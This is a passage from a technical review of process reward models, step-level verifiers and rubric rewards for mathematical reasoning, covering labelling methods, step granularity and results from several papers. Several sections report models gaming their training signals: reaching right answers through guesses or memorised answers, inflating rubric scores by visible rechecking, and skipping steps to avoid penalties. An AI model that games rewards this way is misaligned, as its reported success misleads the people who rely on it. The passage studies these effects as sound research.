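| Rollouts by the Qwen team | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

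Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and worst on olympiad problems. The cleanest comparison is between the Qwen team's rollouts and its model judge, because both labelled the same solutions. The judge did much better on hard problems.

The two rollout-trained PRMs failed on Omni-MATH in different ways. The one trained on Wang and colleagues' labels accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but located the mistake in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The other located 12.1% of the mistakes but rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. The calculation above would predict both failures. A completer that often recovers from mistakes causes wrong steps to be labelled as good in the training data, and one that rarely solves the problem causes sound steps to be labelled as bad.

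The most direct evidence comes from solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Averaged over the four collections, the PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' labels found the mistake in 3.8% of these solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two machine methods by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels. The filter discards disputed solutions rather than correcting them, so if the judge marked line 1 of the flawed shirt solution as wrong and the rollouts marked it as correct, the solution would be left out of the training data.

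They also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as good. The hard rule, which requires only one, gave the best results, and stricter thresholds tended to do worse at both finding errors and choosing answers. A threshold of four would have caught the false line in the shirt example, but it would also mark many sound steps as bad in problems that the completer usually gets wrong, and that evidently did more harm. Hard labels clearly beat soft ones once the filter had removed the disputed solutions. Before filtering, the two performed about the same, presumably because noise hid the difference.

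The team's released seven-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 and found the mistake in 53.9% of solutions that reached the right answer but contained a wrong step. Machine labels can therefore do better than PRM800K, at least when two methods check each other and the dataset is large. Unfiltered labels remain a problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for locating errors.

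### How large a step should be

All these methods require solutions to be divided into steps. Most researchers split the text at blank lines, which models use inconsistently. In the solutions collected for *ProcessBench*, the pieces between blank lines ranged from fragments of a thought to long paragraphs containing several, so the team had a language model insert new breaks before anyone labelled the steps.

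Very small steps can be redundant. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example whose first three steps are correct but repeat the same reasoning. A PRM trained on it would receive three positive labels for one piece of progress. They merged neighbouring steps into larger ones, gave each merged step the label of its last part, and trained first on the merged steps and then on the originals. The labels came from PRM800K, so errors in rollout labels did not affect the results.

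Merging pairs of steps raised best-of-N accuracy in all twelve comparisons, which covered two base models, three training objectives and two sets of problems. The average gains ranged from 0.5 to 3.4 points. Merging two or three steps generally worked best. For one training objective, merging four steps eliminated the gain on grade-school problems and gave lower accuracy on MATH than no merging.

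The results support mixing step sizes rather than using any single size, because the original fine steps stayed in the training data. They don't establish that redundancy was the problem, since merging also adds training examples and Hu and colleagues report no comparison with an equal amount of another kind of extra data. Labelling a merged step by its last part can also hide a mistake. If step 4 is wrong and step 5 repairs it, the merged step is labelled good.

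The size of a step matters again when a verifier guides a model as it writes. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps, the verifier keeps the best few, and the model continues from those. In best-of-N, the verifier checks only complete solutions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) treated these methods as the two ends of one scale in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, and varied *g*, the number of steps between checks.

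An idealised case shows why frequent checks could help. Suppose a typist hits 26 keys at random to produce a particular six-letter word, and a perfect verifier confirms every correct piece. If the verifier checks each letter, the typist needs 6 × 26 = 156 attempts on average. Checking three letters at a time raises the average to 2 × 26³ = 35,152, and checking only whole words raises it to 26⁶, about 309 million.

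Language models are much better than random typists, and verifiers use computing power and make mistakes. Suppose a search for a 12-step solution keeps 4 partial solutions and tries 4 continuations of each. With a check after every step, the verifier scores 192 candidates and the model writes 192 steps. In the version of the search that Chen and colleagues used, checking after every third step reduces this to 64 candidates and 96 steps. The saved computing power can go towards a wider search or a larger verifier.

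The best interval between checks depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong model for its size, did best on MATH with a check every three steps, scoring about 4 points higher than with a check at every step. It reached about 88% with roughly a quarter of the computing power that step-by-step checking needed for 87.5%. A smaller mathematics model did best with a check every two steps, and checking every four steps hurt its performance. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, needed a check at every step on MATH. On the harder AIME competition, all three models tended to do better with sparser checks, given enough computing power.

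This is partly because many checks changed nothing. For one small PRM, more than half of the score differences across two steps were below 1% of the score range. Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual step is too small to be a meaningful unit of thought, but the verifier may instead fail to detect what changes from one step to the next. Because Chen and colleagues measured only final answers, their results are about using a verifier efficiently and don't settle how finely a solution must be checked to establish that it is sound. In 2026, *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* still lists the best mixture of coarse and fine checks as an unaddressed question.

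### Mathematical verifiers in other subjects

OpenAI's exam results had suggested that a PRM's advantage carries over to physics and chemistry. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematical PRMs much more broadly, on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a college-level test. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to its lowest step score. The table compares this weighted vote with an ordinary majority vote, in percentage points.

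| Subject | Majority vote | Change with a PRM trained on rollout labels | Change with a PRM from the Qwen team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Each subject has about 150 questions, so a change of less than one point is around one question. The gains are clear only in subjects that involve a lot of calculation. Training a PRM on mathematical steps seems to help wherever similar steps occur, but there is little sign that the PRM learns to recognise sound reasoning in general.

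Zeng and colleagues responded by training on more subjects. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 84,098 solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, and had Llama-3.1-70B find the first bad step in each. On law questions, the resulting PRM improved on majority voting by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the Qwen team's PRM. The weak transfer was therefore at least partly due to training data, although the new PRM had trained on other questions from the same test.

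The researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted, about 75% overall. They estimate that PRM800K's human labels are correct about 80% of the time.

When Zeng and colleagues took away the definitions of good and bad steps and the correct answer, agreement on the first group fell from 83% to 7%. The group had only 30 solutions, but chance cannot explain so large a drop. They removed both aids together, so the test does not show which mattered more. Still, they stress that the answer gives the labelling model essential context, and they instruct it to count a step as bad if it contradicts the correct answer. Labels made this way therefore depend partly on the outcome, even though no rollouts are involved.

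### Step judges and whole-solution judges

Lee and colleagues used the same questions and labels to test whether judging steps is worthwhile outside mathematics. They compared the usual PRM and ORM and two generative judges. Both generative judges first wrote out a check of the solution, then one gave a verdict on each step and the other gave a single verdict.

| Judge | In mathematics | Across 14 subjects |
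|---|---|---|
| Writes a check, gives one verdict | Best overall | Best overall |
| Writes a check, gives a verdict on each step | Slightly behind the best | Not competitive |
| Scores each step (PRM) | Better than the ORM | About equal to the ORM |
| Scores the whole solution (ORM) | Weakest | About equal to the PRM |

The winning judge gave a single verdict on each solution, but it checked more than the final answer, because its instructions told it to verify the solution step by step first. Even the ordinary ORM used the steps. Both kinds of whole-solution judge became much less accurate when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the last step unchanged.

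Lee and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results of step judges, one of which is that errors compound. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps will reject at least one step in 14% of sound five-step solutions and 60% of thirty-step ones. They formalise this for judges that multiply step scores, where the errors in the logarithms of the scores add up. If the random part of each error has a variance of at least σ², and errors at different steps do not cancel too much, the expected squared error for a solution of *T* steps is at least (σ² − 2γ)*T*, where γ measures the cancellation. For a whole-solution judge, they derive a limit that does not depend on *T*.

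The contrast follows partly from the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the random error of a whole-solution judge does not grow with solution length, which is the point at issue, and that a correct final step implies every earlier step was correct. The PRM in the experiments used the lowest step score, not the product of the step scores.

The measurements partly support the theory. Both kinds of step judge lost more accuracy on long solutions than the whole-solution judges did. Across the 14 subjects, however, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative step judge and only −0.06 for the PRM. Length may help explain why the generative step judge did badly, but it explains little about the PRM's performance.

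The other reason is label noise. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the step labels in PRM800K, the PRM got much worse, while the generative step judge held up well. But the generative judge failed on the multi-subject data, partly because of how its training data was prepared. The researchers trained it on a written check only if the check's verdicts on the steps matched the existing labels. Long solutions seldom passed this filter, so the judge trained mostly on short ones, and it did worst in the subjects where the mismatch was greatest.

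Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mistake by the judge. Among the 3,400 *ProcessBench* solutions, 521 (15.3%) contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Lee and colleagues treat these as recoveries from an error and mark a judge down for rejecting them, while Zhang and colleagues treat them as flawed and mark a PRM down for accepting them. A strict step judge will therefore look bad by the first standard and good by the second. Some of these solutions are probably real recoveries and others are lucky, but neither team separated the two.

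The multi-subject comparison used only the lenient standard. The whole-solution judges were trained on reliable labels of the same thing the test measured, whether a multiple-choice answer was right, while the step judges were trained on labels that were wrong about a quarter of the time. The comparison is good evidence that noisy step labels are a poor way to pick right answers in law or history, but it doesn't show which judge would be better at finding a bad legal argument. Lee and colleagues recommend step judges when solutions are short and labels are clean, and whole-solution judges when labels are noisy or solutions often recover from errors.

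### Learning to check steps from outcome verdicts

If a judge that gives one verdict on a whole solution already reads the steps, training it to give better verdicts might also make it better at checking those steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a method called TIPS. A language model reads a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is right. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels never affect the reward directly, but the training update applies to everything the model wrote, including those labels.

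TIPS used only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. With it, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with four billion parameters, improved its F1 score for finding the first error in a solution from 60.3 to 85.2. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3, and GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, given only instructions, scored about 79. Only o1-mini scored higher than the TIPS-trained model. The instruction-following version of the same small model scored 77.7 with TIPS, compared with 45.3 and 41.5 with two earlier methods for extracting step scores from outcome labels, which used about sixty times as much data.

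Fan and colleagues found that the instruction-following model needed to reason in writing to benefit much from training. Its F1 score rose by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave the labels alone. The predictions of Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained verifier had also come to resemble human step labels, although that verifier wrote no reasoning.

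Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*P*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

Here *D* is whether the solution is right, *R* is what the model has taken in before it starts writing, *P* is how often its verdict is wrong, and *Y* is the set of true step labels. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons. The second is the uncertainty associated with its remaining errors. The third is how uncertain the outcome would still be if the model knew exactly which steps were valid.

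False positives enlarge the third term. Suppose that half of the solutions are right, that a first reading gives no clue which half, and that 5% of the verdicts are wrong. The first two terms are then 1 and 0.29 bits. In the GSM8K part of *ProcessBench*, knowing whether a solution contains a wrong step leaves about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is right, so the reasoning must carry at least 0.60 bits about the steps. In the Omni-MATH part, where a third of the flawed solutions have the right answer, the uncertainty is about 0.70 bits, and the guaranteed minimum falls almost to zero. Knowing which step is wrong would reduce the uncertainty somewhat. The thinking model's F1 score on Omni-MATH rose from 59.4 to 80.0, a much larger gain than this minimum requires.

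The link between steps and outcome is even looser when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many turns, because something the agent didn't do can make the task fail. In this setting, TIPS improved three models' accuracy in locating the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, though one model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on one of the four sets of tasks.

Models trained this way can also learn a shortcut. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, its verdicts on outcomes improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it learned to detect that a solution was wrong without working out where. A version first trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdicts stop improving and the written reasoning starts getting shorter.

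Better error-finding again did little to improve the choice of answers. The thinking model's best-of-8 accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.3%, although perfect selection would have reached 78.1%. The reward also does not favour finding the mistake in a solution like the flawed shirt one. A model that flags line 1 and therefore predicts that the final answer is wrong gets no reward, because the solution still reaches the correct answer of 25, while a model that misses the mistake gets the full reward.

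## Correct answers without valid derivations

The wrong steps in grade-school solutions were mostly slips and garbled sentences. On harder problems, models also guess, generalise from a few cases, or write down an answer that doesn't follow from their working. Checking only the final answer rewards all of these if the answer is right.

In training, such false positives do more harm than random errors in the check, which tend to average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of models trained to write programs that pass tests, calls a persistent false positive "a standing reward for a specific wrong program". A guess that gives the right answer to a mathematics problem likewise earns the reward every time the model makes it.

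### Olympiad problems

In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for right answers. The resulting dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 58 proof problems and 146 problems with a final answer. The problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the preliminary round of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, an Nvidia training dataset. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Three different experts reviewed each label in turn.

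| Source | Problems | Right answers | Soundly derived | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad | 59 | 52 | 28 | 53.8% |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (39.7%) | 49.6% |

About half of the right answers had flawed derivations. The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that are flawed, but its table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with sound derivations, which makes the flawed share 42.3%.

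Some of these derivations are clearly invalid. In one problem, the model was given three lengths in a triangle and had to find the value of an expression. It reduced the expression to 5(*x* − 3)/(*x* − 5), where *x* is the length of an unknown side, and then wrote that this equals 3. That is the right answer, but the reduced expression equals 3 only if *x* is 0, which is impossible in a triangle.

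How often a correct answer lacks a valid derivation depends heavily on the model. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people graded model-written proofs, including some for problems with a final answer. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final-answer accuracy fell by only 8%, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. The kind of task probably matters too. *ContextRL* (2026) reports on a model trained on questions about images. In one pass through the training data, a model judge found that 8.9% of its responses had a matching answer but mistaken reasoning, which is roughly 15% of the responses with a matching answer.

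### How much rigour an answer needs

Guo and colleagues grade every solution as a written proof. This is fair for the IMO, because its problems typically ask contestants to "determine all" objects of some kind, and most of the work is proving that there are no others. One solution listed the four correct pairs of numbers but did not properly rule out others. The score of 0 out of 13 is evidence that the models could find IMO answers without being able to prove them, but it doesn't mean that all 13 were lucky.

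The standard is harder to defend for problems that ask for a single value. One Chinese olympiad problem gives *f*(0) = 1008 and two conditions that hold for every *x*:

*f*(*x* + 4) − *f*(*x*) ≤ 2(*x* + 1) and *f*(*x* + 12) − *f*(*x*) ≥ 6(*x* + 5).

The problem is to find *f*(2016)/2016. The model assumed that *f* was quadratic, found a quadratic that fits, and answered 504. The annotators marked this as a guess because the problem does not specify that *f* is quadratic. But the quadratic satisfies both conditions, and the problem implies that there is only one answer, so any function that fits must give it, and a contestant could safely use the same trick. The proper derivation is also short. Using the first condition three times gives *f*(*x* + 12) − *f*(*x*) ≤ 6(*x* + 5), so both conditions must hold with equality, which fixes *f*(2016).

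The trick does not work when a problem asks for a maximum. Another problem asked for the largest possible root of a polynomial with five real roots. The solution assumed that the other four roots were equal and got the right answer, 4. This proves that 4 is possible but doesn't rule out a larger root when the other four are not all equal.

Strict marking can also penalise a sound derivation. In one problem, a station chooses each week's password at random from the three it did not use the week before. The task is to find the probability that password A, used in week 1, is used again in week 7. The model calculated the probability correctly week by week and got 61/243. It then checked this answer with a general formula that had a sign error, made a second sign error when applying it, and got 61/243 again. The annotators marked the solution as flawed, although only the unnecessary check was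 wrong.

A judge can assess different kinds of gap separately instead of giving a single strict verdict. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one model judge for unsupported claims and handles conclusions drawn from a few test values separately. MathOlympiadEval labels error types (59.8% of the flawed solutions contained mainly logical fallacies and 34.1% mainly guesses), but neither label distinguishes a harmless gap from a lucky answer. Its headline figure is best read as the share of right answers that would lose marks as proofs, and the share reached through luck or recall must be smaller.

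### Six kinds of flawed solution

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how a model reaches right answers through unsound reasoning. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for right answers and sampled four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, which four PhD students tested and refined by reading the solutions.

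| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model uses a rule without checking that it applies | Dividing by *x* without ruling out 0, when *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model infers a general rule from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring *n*² + *n* always even | 21 |
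| Miracle steps | The working fails, then the right expression appears | Writing *x* = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes a convenient special case | Treating a triangle as equilateral, which happens to give the maximum area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The errors cancel or cannot affect the answer | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

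The flawed shirt solution would count as outcome irrelevance, because its two mistakes cancel.

One solution in the paper combines three of the types. The problem asks for every pair of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfies a complicated equation. After two pairs failed, the model tried *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, which is the right answer, but it did not derive this pair and checked it only for *n* = 1. When it tried to show that no other pair works, it calculated *f*(*f*(*n*)) as *n*² instead of *n*. This error made its own answer fail the equation, but the model still gave that answer.

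### Answering without working

Mang and colleagues suspected that in cases like this the model could reach the answer without the derivation. They tested this by making it answer without any working and collecting the 64 most likely answers that a search found. These included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other types of flaw.

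Random guessing cannot explain these rates, because answers to the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues also think it unlikely that the problems were simply easy, because the model got fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones right at the first attempt, even with working. They conclude that answers memorised from the model's original training text probably contributed to these rates, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

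The printed candidate answers also suggest a good deal of educated guessing. One problem concerns a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13, and the answer is 468. Of the 13 candidates shown, 12 are multiples of 13. Another problem involves counting winning positions in a game with up to 2,024 tokens, and the candidates include a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024. These look like numbers built from the problem statement, although one could still be a remembered answer.

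The comparison between 83% and 63% also has a selection effect. A solution can count as a miracle step only if the right answer appeared after the working had failed, so the category over-represents problems whose answers the model can reach in some other way, through memory or good guessing. The sample may also be small. If the probe used the 21 miracle-step solutions in the table, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. Problems published after the model's training would be a better test, since the model could not have memorised their answers.

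Guessing from the numbers in a question should generalise better than recalling a memorised answer, because guessing will sometimes work on a new problem and a memorised answer won't.

### Leading models in 2025

Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave each question once to four leading models of the time and had people grade the results.

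| Model | Right answers | Flawed derivations among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates would be lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions that invite flawed solutions. Much stronger models have since replaced all four. The marking was also strict. In one question, points D, E, C and F lie on a line, and the graders faulted every model for not considering other orders of the points. o4-mini's rate may be partly due to terse answers that left out steps.

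### Scoring a solution against a rubric

Models are better at identifying flawed solutions when they are given a list of common errors, such as guessing and circular reasoning. Guo and colleagues had models judge the MathOlympiadEval solutions either whole or step by step, with or without such a list. The table gives each model's F1 score for identifying flawed solutions.

| Judge | Whole | Step by step | Whole, with error list | Step by step, with error list |
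|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

For three of the four judges, the error list helped more than dividing the solution into steps. All four did best with both.

A rubric can be more specific still, by listing what a sound solution to one particular problem has to contain. Mang and colleagues built what they call a rubric reward model in three stages:

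1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. Its instructions were to give credit for any valid method and to reward specific actions, not vague qualities such as clarity. The researchers dropped problems that Gemini itself answered wrongly.
2. Gemini scored a range of solutions against these rubrics. When people checked 1,320 cases, they disagreed with 19 of the scores.
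3. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict Gemini's scores. It reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Dividing by ten gives the reward.

The instructions to Gemini include an example rubric for proving that (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) are the corners of a square. It gives one point for stating a strategy, six for verifying the properties the strategy needs, and three for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal cannot get full marks, because any rhombus has four equal sides.

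A rubric for the shirt problem might give four points for the first discount, four for the second and two for the conclusion. The flawed solution would then earn at most 2 of the 10 points, a score of 0.2, whereas an answer check would give it 1. A solution that calculated the first discount correctly but stopped at 30 would earn 0.4, so correct partial work would score higher than a lucky answer.

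A PRM scores each step by general standards. The rubric model uses standards written for each problem but gives the whole solution a single score, so its reward is no finer-grained than that of other whole-solution judges. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) instead applies the same general rubric to every mathematics solution, scoring qualities such as whether the steps are coherent and whether they justify the answer.

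Mang and colleagues compared three ways of detecting flawed solutions with correct answers. The rubric model had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small model given only the list of six failure types and 0.38 for the PRM ReasonFlux-PRM-7B. However, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric model gave full marks were unsound.

Mang and colleagues may have chosen a weak PRM. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two of the Qwen team's PRMs on *ProcessBench* solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The PRMs had F1 scores of 80 and 82 out of 100, though they only had to flag these solutions, which is easier than locating the mistake. Mang and colleagues used different solutions, so the scores are not directly comparable. More importantly, they used their PRM only as a detector and never trained a model on its scores, so their experiment cannot show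 whether rubrics make a better reward than step scores.

### What rubric training changed

For the training comparison, they took the same four-billion-parameter base model and about 9,000 problems. They trained one copy with a reward for right answers and another with the rubric score alone. Their main measure is Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of *N* attempts reaches the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires Gemini to judge that attempt's reasoning sound. The results for 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem were:

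| Measure | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Rubric training greatly increased both figures. Among the problems that a model answered correctly at least once, the share with at least one sound solution rose from 46% to 75%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a measure that allows 1,024 attempts shows what a model can do occasionally rather than usually. But the rubric-trained model also led on three other sets of problems and when fewer attempts were allowed.

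Gemini could also have passed unsound solutions, since even a low error rate can produce mistakes over so many attempts. In a human check, it passed 9 of 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed. Eight of the nine came from the answer-trained model, so these errors probably did not exaggerate the rubric's benefit.

The types of flaw changed as well:

| Type of flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
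|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

The paper's most striking result is the 71% fall in miracle steps, but the counts exclude flawed solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Mang and colleagues excluded these on the reasoning that a rubric could not have corrected them. The exclusion favours the rubric-trained model, because training pushed it towards high rubric scores and so made its flawed solutions more likely to be left out.

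The human labels suggest a smaller improvement. Annotators found flaws in 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 right answers (38%) and in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%), a difference that could be due to chance. The two models solved different sets of questions, and the extra ones the rubric-trained model solved may have been harder. Still, the labels give little evidence that right answers became much more likely to rest on sound reasoning. Rubric training seems to have helped mainly by making the model better at solving the problems.

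The remaining flaws may have become less serious. In one problem, a point goes through six rounds of the same three moves, which are a reflection in the *x*-axis, a shift up by 2 and a reflection in the *y*-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Two rounds return any point to its original position, so six do too, and the answer is (−7, −1). The answer-trained model mistook each move for a whole round and so undid only two rounds. Its answer was right because two is also even, but its method would have failed with five rounds. The rubric-trained model proved that two rounds cancel and derived the answer correctly, then made a slip in an unnecessary check. The paper counts both solutions as false positives. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in outcome irrelevance to cases like the second, since longer derivations leave more room for harmless slips.

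The gains might also come from Gemini rather than the rubrics. Gemini wrote every rubric and supplied every score used to train the reward model, and it is far more capable than the model that the researchers trained. The researchers did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics because they considered it too expensive, and they list this as a limitation.

### Rubrics for single steps, and a penalty for flaws

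*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of granularity by comparing two rewards that used the same rubrics and judge. One added up the rubric points and applied the total to the whole solution. The other had the judge match each rubric item to a step and rewarded only that step, on top of the usual reward for a right answer. For example, one problem is to find *xy* + 1/(*xy*) given *x* + 1/*y* = 3 and *y* + 1/*x* = 4. Its rubric has items for multiplying the equations to get 12, expanding the product to *xy* + 2 + 1/(*xy*), and concluding that the answer is 10, as well as a penalty for forgetting the 2.

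Over six sets of mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 69.0% when trained on whole-solution scores and 72.5% when trained on step scores. The whole-solution rubric also seems to have taught the model a shortcut, because visible rechecking raised its score. After training with that rubric, the model used about 25 self-correcting phrases per solution, compared with 15 under step scoring and one before training.

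There is less evidence that step scoring made the reasoning behind correct answers sounder. On AIME 2025, a model judge found wrong steps in 2 of 12 correct answers after training with whole-solution scoring, and in none of 14 after training with step scoring. The paper reports that the share of solutions that were both correct and fully sound rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, but this is an increase of only four solutions, from 10 to 14.

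Ding and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They kept the reward for correct answers but reduced it when a judge found a flaw in the reasoning. Correct answers with sound reasoning earned 1, correct answers with flawed reasoning earned 0, and wrong answers earned −1. Training compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so whether it reinforces a flawed solution depends on the other attempts. If the other seven attempts are all wrong, the average is −0.875 and training reinforces the flawed solution. If five are sound and two are wrong, the average is 0.375 and training discourages it. Ding and colleagues wanted training to switch from reinforcing flawed solutions to discouraging them because they had found that such solutions speed up learning at first but hold it back later.

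For a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell on all three test sets, as judged by another model:

| Test set | Answer reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% |

People who read 20 correct answers from each model on each question set found the same pattern. The number with flawed reasoning fell from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7 on the three sets. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points. The penalty had the least effect on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions where a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The model had trained only on mathematics.

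Ding and colleagues also tried a finer version of the reward, based on the proportion of correct steps before the model's first error. The model learned to write only the steps in which it was very confident, so its solutions skipped parts of the argument, one of the faults the researchers had set out to remove.

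## What training on final answers does to written reasoning

Training on final answers rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, but sound derivations reach the right answer more often. This training could therefore improve a model's reasoning even if nobody checks the reasoning itself. Two papers that tested this reached different results. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found that reasoning becomes sounder from the start of training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that on many tasks the reasoning ends up vague or irrelevant to the answer.

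### Why answer rewards might favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues start from a short calculation. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts at a problem contain sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α, and flawed ones with probability β. In a large group, Group Relative Policy Optimization then gives these average scores, where σ is the spread of the rewards:

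- (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ for sound attempts, and
- −*p*(α − β)/σ for flawed attempts.

If α is greater than β, sound attempts earn more than the average reward on average and flawed attempts earn less, so training favours sound reasoning. For example, if *p* is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the average reward is 0.41. Sound attempts earn 0.49 more than that on average, and flawed attempts earn 0.21 less.

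A flawed attempt that reaches the right answer still earns the full reward. In the example, 27% of all attempts are sound and right, and 14% are flawed and right, so about a third of the right answers come from flawed reasoning. If training made every attempt with a right answer more likely by the same factor, sound reasoning would rise from 30% of attempts towards 66%, but about a third of the right answers would still come from flawed reasoning. That share can fall only if the model also learns which methods tend to work and applies them more widely, which is not guaranteed.

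Sound reasoning also loses its advantage when a shortcut always works, because α and β are then both 1. For example, subtracting 15 always gives the right answer if every shirt costs 40. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail, and that training may then reinforce bad habits the model already had.

The same algebra applies to any property that correlates with right answers, not only sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" with "long" to explain why solutions grow longer during training.

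### Counting sound solutions

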